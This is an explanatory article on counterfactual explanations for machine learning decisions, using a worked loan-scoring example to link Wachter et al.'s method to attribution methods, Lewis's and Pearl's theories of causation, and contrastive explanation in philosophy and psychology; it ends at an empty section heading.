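# Counterfactual explanations in machine learning, from single decisions to the plans of agents

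## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it is for

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an automated decision to come out another way. It is usually a sentence such as "with an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan". Machine learning researchers took up the idea in the 2010s to explain systems too complicated to describe from the inside. In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost applied it to document classification, asking which words would have to be removed from a web page before a filter stopped labelling it as adult content. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave it a more general form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They define it as a statement that a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those values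 had been different. Ideally, the alternative values differ as little as possible from the real ones.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores its applicants on two numbers, income and savings, both in thousands of pounds:

score = income/10 + savings/5 − 6

The bank lends if the score is 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores 3 + 1 − 6 = −2, so the bank refuses. With an income of 50 and the same savings, the applicant would have scored 0, and the bank would have lent.

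A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Its features are the quantities it uses, here income and savings. The factual is the real input whose outcome needs explaining, here the applicant's income and savings, (30, 5). If we plot income on one axis and savings on the other, the pairs that score exactly 0 form a straight line, income + 2 × savings = 60. This line is the decision boundary, with refusals on one side and approvals on the line and beyond it. Classifiers used in practice may have thousands of features and a curved boundary, but a counterfactual explanation still pairs the factual with some point across the boundary.

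There are many such points, and some make better explanations than others. The table gives four candidates for this applicant.

| Income | Savings | Score | Decision | Features changed | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | −0.5 | refuse | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | approve | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 | approve | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 36 | 12 | 0 | approve | 2 | 13 | 9.2 |

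An income of 45 would be a large improvement, but the bank would still refuse. That candidate lacks validity, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define as the model actually assigning the counterfactual to the other class. The other three candidates are valid but differ in proximity, which is how close the counterfactual is to the factual, and in sparsity, which is how few features it changes.

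Proximity depends on how one measures distance. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) adds up the absolute changes, and by that measure extra savings alone (10) are closer to the applicant's current situation than the mixed change (13). The benchmark library *CEL* (2026) uses straight-line distance for numerical features, which makes the mixed change slightly closer. The mixed change is less sparse, though, because the applicant has to alter two things. Some methods for producing counterfactuals minimise the set of features to change, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), while others allow broader changes as long as the total shift stays small.

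### Why a list of weights is a different thing

Feature attribution, the better-known way to explain a single prediction, gives each feature a number for how much it contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which generates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction among the features.

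The loan rule is simple enough that we can compute its SHAP weights by hand. For a linear rule with independent features, a feature's weight is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 15, and so scores 1. Our applicant's income then gets a weight of 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1 and the savings get 0.2 × (5 − 15) = −2, which together account for the drop from 1 to −2. These weights show that low savings reduced the applicant's score twice as much as low income did, but they don't show that £10,000 more in savings would have been enough to get the loan.

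Now suppose the bank's customers had a higher average income of 60 and lower average savings of 5. The average score is still 1, but SHAP now assigns −3 to income and 0 to savings. Savings therefore appear unimportant, even though the rule and the applicant are unchanged and another £10,000 of savings would still have secured the loan. SHAP compares the applicant with the average customer, while a refused applicant mostly cares about the decision boundary.

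Computing the weights for the decision itself, rather than for the score behind it, does not do enough to fix this problem, as Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) found in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They compared two rules with three yes-or-no features, all present in the case at hand. Under the first rule, the decision stands as long as either of the first two features is present, so both must be removed to change it. The second rule requires both of those features, so removing either one changes the decision. SHAP gives the three features weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under both rules.

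The same thing happened with data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on a sample of 71,938 loans and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted risk of default above 23%. For one refused applicant, bringing either the loan amount or the income to the average was enough for approval. When they lowered the limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the SHAP weights stayed at 0.5 each.

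*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond these chosen cases to a general result. It proves that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output. Linear models are an exception, since someone who knows the averages can usually work back from the weights to the coefficients. The theorem is about the worst case over a whole class of models, so the weights may still be informative about a particular network. However, the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. For a definite question about what a change would do, it recommends running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

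LIME has a related problem in that its explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood it samples. Wachter and colleagues drew a curved score function of one variable and fitted straight lines around the same point at several widths. Some sloped up and others down. They then asked what value of the variable would bring the score to −10. The line that matched the curve exactly at the starting point gave −2.5, where the true score was 91.5, whereas the counterfactual was 2.15.

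Attribution is still useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A developer wants that kind of overview, and a single counterfactual might never supply it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such local approximations to scientific models like Newtonian physics, which serve people well if they know where the model breaks down. A loan applicant generally doesn't know where a local approximation breaks down.

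Counterfactuals also depend on the choice of replacement value. The Lending Club study brought features to their average, but when Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead used the value typical of similar approved applicants, loan size dropped out of the explanations and low income took its place. The difference between counterfactual and factual, such as "+20 income, +0 savings", is itself a list of weights, and it points towards a changed decision. But Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no method can always point towards a changed decision and also give similar people similar answers. For example, if a rule approves low and high values of a feature and rejects the middle, two applicants just either side of the midpoint are almost identical, but the smallest change that gets approval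 is an increase for one and a decrease for the other.

### Understanding, contesting, changing

Wachter and colleagues asked what a person who receives a decision would do with an explanation of it. They proposed three aims: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what would have to change to get a better result from the same model in future. They argued that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic, or opening the "black box".

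Counterfactuals most clearly help with understanding, because they report how a decision depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal workings. People can hold about seven items in working memory, but even a small neural network that Wachter and colleagues used as a demonstration, which predicted law students' first-year grades, had 941 weights. Leading networks of the time had more than ten million. To justify calling a counterfactual an explanation, Wachter and colleagues borrowed an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, that a fact is a reason for someone's belief if they would stop holding the belief were the fact false. Likewise, a fact is a reason for a model's output if the model would not have produced that output were the fact false.

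Counterfactual explanations give only a limited understanding of a system, though. An applicant who is told that an income of 50 would have been enough does not learn that savings count double. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to know how a system works, and that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test it for racial bias.

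For contesting a decision, the useful thing is to know which data mattered. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and someone looking for an error would otherwise have to check them all. If the bank has an income of 30 on file and the applicant really earns 52, the sentence about income leads straight to the wrong entry. (Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to such an explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and recommended giving one anyway.)

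Changing future decisions is the most demanding of the aims. The advice holds only if the bank still uses the same rule when the applicant reapplies. It can also fail because changing one fact about a person can change others. Someone who raises their income by switching careers, for example, may also alter other features the model uses. Predicting what would happen to this applicant after a career change is a causal question, and answering it takes a model of the world as well as a model of the bank's decisions. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided using a causal model of the world. They noted that treating features as independent makes sense when a person is checking records for mistakes, which supports using their method to contest decisions, but much less so to give advice.

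The aims can therefore call for different counterfactuals in the same case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack but would not have warned him if he had been a woman. The explanation is true but useless as guidance. In a loan decision, an explanation of the same form might be an applicant's strongest ground for complaint.

The claim is right that the applicant does not have to see inside the black box. But somebody still has to run the model, as it stood on the day of the decision, on altered inputs. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested computing counterfactuals at the time or archiving a copy of the model, and giving individuals or outside auditors a way to query it. Without that access, the applicant has to trust the bank's statement that 50 would have been enough.

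### Agents that act in steps

The bank gives one answer to one input, so it is fairly clear what to vary. It is much less clear for a system that acts in steps, such as the self-driving taxi that Gajcin and Dusparic use as an example. The taxi's state is everything relevant about its situation at a given moment, such as its position, its passengers and which roads are closed. An action, such as a left turn, leads from one state to the next. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the starting state to a goal, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the taxi could be in. When outcomes are partly random, researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. Suppose a passenger asks why the taxi took a longer route. One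 answer changes the input, as in the loan example, and says that the taxi would have taken the short road if it had been open. But the taxi may have been on its way to pick up a second passenger, in which case the answer is that with a different goal it would have driven straight to the first passenger's destination. Gajcin and Dusparic also list outside events, social expectations, and the agent's preferences among objectives such as speed and safety as things one could vary. The result that changes may be a single action, a whole plan or the policy. Other researchers vary the behaviour itself. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome, and *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) looks for the smallest change to a trained policy that would produce a desired outcome.

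## Counterfactuals in theories of causation

Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world", an idea they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to explain what it means for one event to cause another. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) takes up David Hume's remark that, without the cause, the effect "never had existed". Most philosophers had preferred Hume's other definition, that a cause is an event regularly followed by effects of a certain kind, but by that definition a falling barometer would wrongly count as a cause of the storms that follow it.

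### Lewis's possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Lewis assumes that we can rank worlds by their overall resemblance to ours, with ties allowed, and that our world comes first. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. (If A is impossible, the sentence is true by default.) Lewis developed this rule in the book *Counterfactuals*, also from 1973.

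The applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5, in thousands of pounds, and the sentence to evaluate is "if the applicant had earned 50, the bank would have lent". In the nearest worlds where the applicant earns 50, the bank presumably has the same rule and the applicant has saved at least as much, so the bank lends and the sentence is true. A world where the applicant earns 50 and the bank still refuses would need a further change, such as a stricter rule.

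Lewis left the ranking of worlds somewhat vague, but he said that the closest worlds usually match actual history exactly until just before the change, even if that requires a small violation of the laws of nature. This gives causation its direction. For example, if the air pressure had been higher, the barometer reading would have been higher, but if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong.

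In the later postscripts to "Causation", Lewis adds that counterfactuals become harder to judge the further they depart from reality. The question of what would have happened without an entire economic depression is puzzling, because some of the firms that went bankrupt existed only because of it. A question about one event within the depression is much easier to answer. This is also a reason to prefer small changes in counterfactual explanations. An applicant with ten times the income would probably differ from the real one in so many other ways that we would learn little from the comparison.

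Lewis says that when two events c and e both happened, e depends causally on c if e would not have happened without c. One event causes another if a chain of such dependences links them. So if e depends on d and d depends on c, then c is a cause of e, even if e would have happened without c.

The chain is meant to handle backup causes. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a missed payment and checks the income of everyone else. An applicant has both a missed payment and a low income. Without the missed payment, the bank would have refused because of the income, so the refusal doesn't depend directly on the missed payment. But the missed payment led to a rejection at the first check, and the refusal depended on that rejection, because if the check had somehow failed to reject the applicant, the missed payment would still have been on file and the bank would never have looked at the income. A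 chain therefore runs from the missed payment to the refusal, and none runs from the low income. Critics doubted that this approach handles every such case, and Lewis later revised the theory fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

### Pearl's structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the ranking of worlds with equations, building on models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A structural causal model has variables, background factors that it leaves unexplained, and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. The equations only work in one direction, from causes to effects. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a value we choose and leave the other equations unchanged. Halpern and Pearl (2005) point out in *Causes and Explanations*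 that the solution of the altered equations can serve as Lewis's closest world.

Suppose people with higher incomes save more. We can add an equation for savings to the bank's scoring rule:

savings = income/5 + thrift

score = income/10 + savings/5 − 6

Thrift is a background factor that covers everything else about a person's saving. What would have happened if our applicant had earned 50? Pearl's method has three steps, which the University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides, calls abduction, action and prediction:

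1. Infer the background factors from what really happened. The applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5, so thrift = 5 − 6 = −1.
2. Intervene by setting income to 50.
3. Predict the rest. Savings become 10 − 1 = 9, and the score becomes 5 + 1.8 − 6 = 0.8.

The bank lends with a score above 0, whereas the counterfactual explanation, which kept savings at 5, gave a score of exactly 0. At an income of 45, the decision depends on whether savings change with income. If we change only the income on the application form, the score is −0.5 and the bank refuses. If the applicant had really earned 45, savings would have been 8, the score would have been 0.1, and the bank would have lent.

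The error can also go the other way. If the better-paid jobs are in expensive cities, savings might equal thrift − income/10. The applicant's thrift would then be 8, and an income of 50 would leave savings of 3 and a score of −0.4. The bank would refuse someone who had done exactly what the explanation described. Some methods for advising applicants use causal models for this reason.

Inferring the background factors first makes the answer specific to this applicant. Under the first savings equation, someone with an income of 50 and a thrift of 0 would have savings of 10, but our applicant would have 9. Researchers also apply these steps to sequences of actions, where the background factors include luck.

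An intervention changes a variable's effects and leaves its causes as they were. If we set savings to 15, income stays at 30. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, Smith (2023) uses this to dispute other researchers' proposal that a counterfactual which gives a person a master's degree should also make them older. Smith argues that intervening on education cuts its link to age. That seems right for questions about the past. But a person who follows advice to get the degree and studies for two years will be two years older, so a causal model meant for advice would need to include the passing of time.

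### Two grounds for one refusal

Now suppose the bank checks both grounds at once and refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment. The applicant again has both. Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The bank would still have refused this applicant if only the income or only the payment record had been better, so by this test neither the low income nor the missed payment caused the refusal.

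Lewis set such cases aside because he lacked "firm naive opinions about them". They are harder to set aside in automated decisions, since any rule with several grounds for refusal will produce them.

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to run the but-for test under altered circumstances. Their own example has two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would have been enough. Applied to the loan, their definition has three conditions for the low income to be an actual cause of the refusal:

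1. The applicant really had a low income, and the bank really refused.
2. There is some way of setting other variables under which the refusal depends on the low income. With the low income left in place, the refusal must also survive those settings, including when we apply only some of them and when we hold any of the remaining variables at their real values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (A low income together with a sneeze doesn't count.)

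To test whether the low income is a cause, we remove the missed payment. The decision now depends on income, as the first half of condition 2 requires. If we leave the low income in place, the bank refuses with or without the missed payment, so the second half holds too. The low income is therefore a cause, and by the same argument, so is the missed payment.

The second half of condition 2 matters for the bank that checks payments first. If we remove the missed payment there, the decision again depends on income. But the bank never ran the income check, so that check did not reject the applicant. If we also keep the income check as it actually was, with no rejection, the bank lends, so the low income correctly fails the condition.

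*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes this 2005 definition as by far the best known, but critics found counterexamples to it. In response, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets us hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. So when we test whether the low income caused the refusal, we can no longer suppose that the applicant had not missed a payment. When the bank checks both grounds at once, the low income and the missed payment together are the cause, and each is only part of a cause. The table lists the causes of the refusal under each definition.

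| Definition | Both grounds checked at once | Payments checked first |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | none | none |
| Lewis, 1973 | left open | missed payment |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | low income, and also missed payment | missed payment |
| Halpern, 2015 | the two together | missed payment |

A counterfactual explanation for this applicant would be "with a higher income and no missed payment, you would have got the loan". It changes the same two facts that Halpern's 2015 definition picks out in the middle column. More generally, when the features are separate inputs that feed directly into the decision, a set of changes satisfies that definition if it flips the decision and every change in it is needed.

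The right-hand column is more of a problem because both banks make the same decision for every combination of income and payment history. A method that uses only inputs and outputs can't tell the banks apart, so it would give both applicants the same explanation, even though the second bank never looked at the income. Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. They think the verdicts should depend on this, since people who disagree about a cause can then argue over which model describes the case better.

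### Explaining to someone in particular

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) distinguish explanations from causes by defining an explanation relative to what the listener knows. They represent this knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible. The outcome must happen in all of them, since the listener already knows about it. The explanation, which may combine several facts, must be a cause of the outcome in every one of these situations where it is true, and it must contain nothing superfluous. Finally, the listener must not already know whether the explanation is true.

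Suppose our applicant knows that the bank refuses people for a low income or a missed payment, but doesn't know whether the bank has one or both on file. "You have a missed payment" is then an explanation, because in every case the applicant considers possible where a payment was missed, missing it is a cause of the refusal. If the applicant already knew about the missed payment, the sentence would still state a cause, but it would not explain the refusal.

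The listener may also know the facts but not the causal model. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to be told about his job. Most loan applicants are like the first person, because they know their income but not the bank's rule. The counterfactual "With an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan" gives them one fact about that rule.

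*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs both the counterfactual and the causal equation that supports it. On Halpern and Pearl's view, whether the equation is needed depends on what the listener already knows. A bank employee who knows the rule needs only the applicant's data. An applicant who wants to know why 50 would have been enough needs something like the equation, though for a large neural network nobody could provide it in a usable form.

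Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and we hear that she went to the Canary Islands. If there is a 10% chance that it was cloudy there and she got her tan at a salon, the holiday explains the tan with a "goodness" of 0.9. Counterfactual explanations usually come without such a number, although the bank may be just as unsure whether savings would have stayed the same if income had been higher.

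### What machine learning kept

Wachter and colleagues kept the idea of the closest world but reversed the search. Lewis starts with a change, such as a higher income, finds the nearest world that contains it, and checks the outcome there. Wachter and colleagues start with the outcome they want and look for the nearest input that produces it. They measure nearness with a distance formula between lists of feature values, while Lewis compares whole worlds, including their histories and laws.

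The reversed search also produces a different kind of sentence. Lewis asks what would have happened if something had not been the case. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* uses the term "necessary reason" for an answer of this form, and "sufficient reason" for new values that would be enough to change the decision. Nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons, and some decisions have no necessary reason. In the paper's example, on a freezing day, a classifier recommends the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would still have recommended the cinema on a mild day, but the beach on a hot one. The recommendation would therefore have changed if the day had been hot, but might not have changed if the day had merely not been freezing.

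The method takes the idea of intervention from Pearl. Wachter and colleagues compare their changes more to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on equations than to Lewis's "miracles", but they change only the model's inputs. They leave out the equations that connect the features to one another, so they also skip the step of inferring a person's background factors. They don't use a definition of actual cause or adjust the explanation to what the listener knows. Leaving out the equations does no harm when the changed feature has no effect on the others. For example, savings of 15 would also have been enough for our applicant under Pearl's method.

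Wachter and colleagues argue that errors in a person's records can reasonably be treated as independent, and they also give a practical reason for doing without a causal model. One of their demonstrations is a neural network that scores women's risk of diabetes from features including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. An organisation would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of how these features affect each other, let alone explain it to a lay person, and the model might be irrelevant anyway. They accept that experts could use such a model, for example doctors deciding which treatment would take a patient out of a risk group.

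Their diabetes network shows why the omission leads to the objection that counterfactual explanations describe the model and not the world. One of the explanations is that a woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. That is true of the network, but it doesn't follow that bringing her insulin to that level would change her risk of diabetes. The insulin level may be more like the barometer reading, since moving the needle would change a forecast but not the weather.

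In a review, Chou and colleagues doubted that counterfactual explanations give people causal understanding. Baron (2023) replies in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* that the way a model's output depends on its inputs is causal. For Baron, understanding a decision means knowing which inputs caused the model to return this output instead of another, which is different from knowing how income and savings affect each other in society. Even if a trained model is a mathematical function, and functions don't cause anything, the bank's computer is a physical machine, and a different number in the income field would have led it to print a different letter.

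This reply covers only the bank's decision, and even there Baron accepts that counterfactual explanations don't reliably reveal all the causes. To remedy this, Baron proposes combining the explanations with tests drawn from the work of Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward.

### A test against Pearl's method

Smith tried to measure how often the two kinds of counterfactual disagree. The experiment used simulated data, very loosely modelled on students taking a course, so that the true causal equations were known. Smith trained a classifier to predict whether a student's result would be at least average. The program DiCE, which produces several counterfactuals for the same case, then generated 30 counterfactuals, and Smith applied Pearl's three steps to each by hand.

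The comparison of Pearl's method with DiCE used three datasets, with ten counterfactuals for each. In the first, one grade affected a second, which affected the result, and Pearl's method contradicted DiCE on three of the ten counterfactuals. In the second, one grade affected both another grade and the result, and there were two contradictions. In the third, the result affected one of the grades, and there were five.

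The rate of ten in 30 is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Smith calls the findings inconclusive and suggests repeating the exercise with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals. At least one contradiction was narrow, with a result of 79.08 against a cut-off of 79.07. In 14 of the 15 student records, the tables list the same background factor for the result as for one of the grades. Something outside the model therefore affected both, so the three structures were not as distinct as they were meant to be.

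The third dataset still shows how a contradiction can arise. One student had a result of 64.0, below the average of 66.84. DiCE proposed raising a grade from 58.9 to 69.7, which changed the classifier's prediction to "above average". But in the true equations that grade was an effect of the result, not a cause, so Pearl's method left the result at about 64. The counterfactual was correct about the classifier, but following it would not have improved the student's result.

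## Contrastive explanation in philosophy, psychology and expert systems

A loan refusal has far more causes than a useful explanation would include. The applicant's low savings helped to cause it, but so did the bank's choice of rule, the applicant's decision to apply and the power supply to the bank's computer. Theories of causation count all of these as causes but don't settle which one to mention. Many philosophers think this depends on what the questioner is comparing the event with, because "why did this happen?" is usually short for "why did this happen rather than that?" A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the event and the alternative.

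### Why this rather than that?

Bas van Fraassen's influential account in *The Scientific Image* (1980) holds that every why-question comes with a contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate it instead of throwing it away, or why he ate the apple and not some other fruit. "He was hungry" answers only the second question.

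In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton used "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the alternative. Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates the terms with a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They agree about the causes but have different foils. The drought explains why India had a famine that year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one when other countries with a drought did not.

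The same thing can happen with a loan. Our applicant, with an income of 30 and savings of 5, scored below the 0 needed for a loan. Suppose the bank lent to two of the applicant's friends, who both score 1. Asha has an income of 30 and savings of 20, while Ben has an income of 60 and savings of 5. If the applicant asks why the bank lent to Asha instead, the answer is low savings, since their incomes are the same. If the applicant asks about Ben, the answer is low income. The refusal and the bank's rule are the same in both cases.

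### Lipton's difference condition

Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In his main example, Smith developed paresis, a form of paralysis caused by syphilis, and Jones didn't. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of his paresis.

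The condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a scientist looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every other relevant way. It also makes explanation easier. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted Smith's paresis from the infection alone, but the infection can still explain why Smith developed it and Jones didn't.

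Lewis had proposed a different test, in which the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, he could explain why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him, since that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited him too, even though it would then not explain his choice. Under the difference condition, an invitation from Oxford would be a counterpart to the one from Monash, so the explanation correctly fails.

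The difference condition works best when there are two real cases to compare. But asking why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell involves only one thermometer, and asking why a bank refused an applicant rather than lending to them involves only one applicant. Real cases also tend to differ in several ways, and Lipton left open which of these differences an explanation should cite.

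He did suggest how to extend the idea to a single case. When we ask about Smith and Jones, we often want to know how Smith's past would have been different if Smith had not become ill. This is a backward counterfactual, because it reasons from a changed effect to its causes. Such questions are often very vague, since an event can fail to happen in many ways. A foil makes them more definite by holding fixed everything that Smith and Jones have in common.

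The search that Wachter and colleagues propose also runs backward, but it handles the vagueness with a distance formula. Its result therefore depends on the formula, whereas Lipton's depends on the comparison case the questioner chose.

### Which alternatives people think of

Many of the psychological findings reached AI researchers through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller's survey of more than 250 publications. One of its main sources is the psychologist Denis Hilton, who treated explanation as a kind of conversation. Speakers normally say only what is relevant and leave out what the listener already knows. For example, faulty seals are a good explanation of why the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, while oxygen in the atmosphere is a bad one, even though both were necessary for the explosion. Oxygen is present at every launch, so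 it doesn't distinguish Challenger's flight from the ones that ended safely.

In their 1986 work on norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind, and that people often construct these alternatives after the event rather than relying on earlier expectations. An event seems abnormal when a more ordinary version is easy to imagine.

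An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows which events people imagine changing. Participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version of the story Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Each group was more likely than the other to change the unusual detail in its own version, whether the route or the time. Participants who instead took the side of the teenager's family more often changed what the teenager had done. A bank and an applicant might therefore complete "if only" differently after a refusal.

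When people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they tend to change events that someone controlled, as well as events that were unusual. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious; she later died. A stop at a bar had delayed him, as had three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. The researchers varied the order of the four events. Participants overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the story and whether or not it was unusual for him. They were less inclined to change the stop when an asthma attack had forced him to make it.

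Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne gave the main character of a story several avoidable delays, and found that people were more likely to imagine undoing the ones they thought inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram studied the effect of timing by asking participants to choose exam questions as if they were teachers. Participants chose easier questions if they believed the students had already studied. The researchers suggested that people find the most recent event easiest to imagine differently, so a teacher who chooses last expects more of the blame. Byrne's *The Rational Imagination* (2005) brings together findings like these and argues that people tend to imagine changing the same kinds of events, including exceptional, controllable and recent ones.

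These experiments give some reason to doubt that the smallest numerical change is always the one a person would think of. But they used short stories, often about deaths, and participants may have been looking for someone to blame. They also measured which changes come to mind, which may not be the changes that would best help someone understand a credit score.

A listener usually has to guess the foil. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton replied, "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, studied how people make this guess. They had 200 people, divided into four groups, read the same 15 short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The first group chose whether the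 questioner meant why Sally and not Frank, why she didn't leave the window closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The other three groups chose among the corresponding events, such as Frank opening the window. The second group chose which could happen next, without knowing what Sally would do, the third chose which was closest to what she did, and the fourth chose which could have happened instead.

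The answers about what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the choice of foil (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. This fits the idea in norm theory that people construct alternatives after the event. But "what could have happened instead?" is almost the same question as "which foil did the questioner have in mind?", so the wording may account for some of the agreement.

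Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the scenarios to four language models. Of these, GPT-5.2 gave answers about what could have happened instead that best predicted its choices of foil, but they explained only 37% of the variation in those choices, compared with 67% for people. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first, and more recent models may do better.

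### What Miller took from this for AI

Miller concluded that explanations are contrastive, selected and social. They are selected because people mention only one or two causes out of many. The story about Mr Jones is only a few paragraphs long, but Hilton's diagram of it has more than 20 events and 30 causes. Explanations are social because the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to believe. Miller adds that probabilities are usually poor explanations unless a cause comes with them.

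He argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and that listing the causes of a decision is not the same as explaining it. His survey uses an imaginary program that classifies arthropods (animals such as insects and spiders) with these features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
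| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If a user asks why the program labelled an image as a spider rather than a beetle, it can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention stingers, which neither animal has. If the user asks why it labelled another image as a fly rather than a beetle, the number of legs is irrelevant, and the program can answer that the animal has five eyes. Having a foil, here the beetle, makes the program's task easier and shows which part of the classification the user doesn't understand. But users often just ask "why a fly?", and the program has to work out the foil or ask for it.

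Some philosophers dispute that every why-question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that people who ask why something happened are sometimes curious and want to hear the whole chain of events. They see contrastive questions as typical of people who are surprised. Most applicants who ask about a refusal are probably surprised, but a regulator might want the whole chain.

Miller points out that because explanation is social, the explainer and the listener can have different goals, and that a system meant to gain people's trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. But someone contesting a decision needs the true reason, convincing or not.

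In 2018 Miller formalized the difference condition using structural causal models and Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, the answer to "why P rather than Q?" pairs the real values of some variables with different values of the same variables. The real values must be at least part of a cause of P, and the different values must be at least part of a cause of Q in a situation where Q happens. Miller gives one version of the definition for when Q, the foil, is an imagined outcome of the same case, and another for when Q really happened in a different case.

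If the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it, the answer could be "savings of 5 rather than 15", where 15 comes from an imagined situation in which the bank lends. This deals with the thermometer problem, because the imagined situation replaces a second real case. If the applicant asks for a comparison with Asha, the answer is "savings of 5 rather than 20", and both numbers are in the bank's files.

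### From MYCIN's rules to "why not?"

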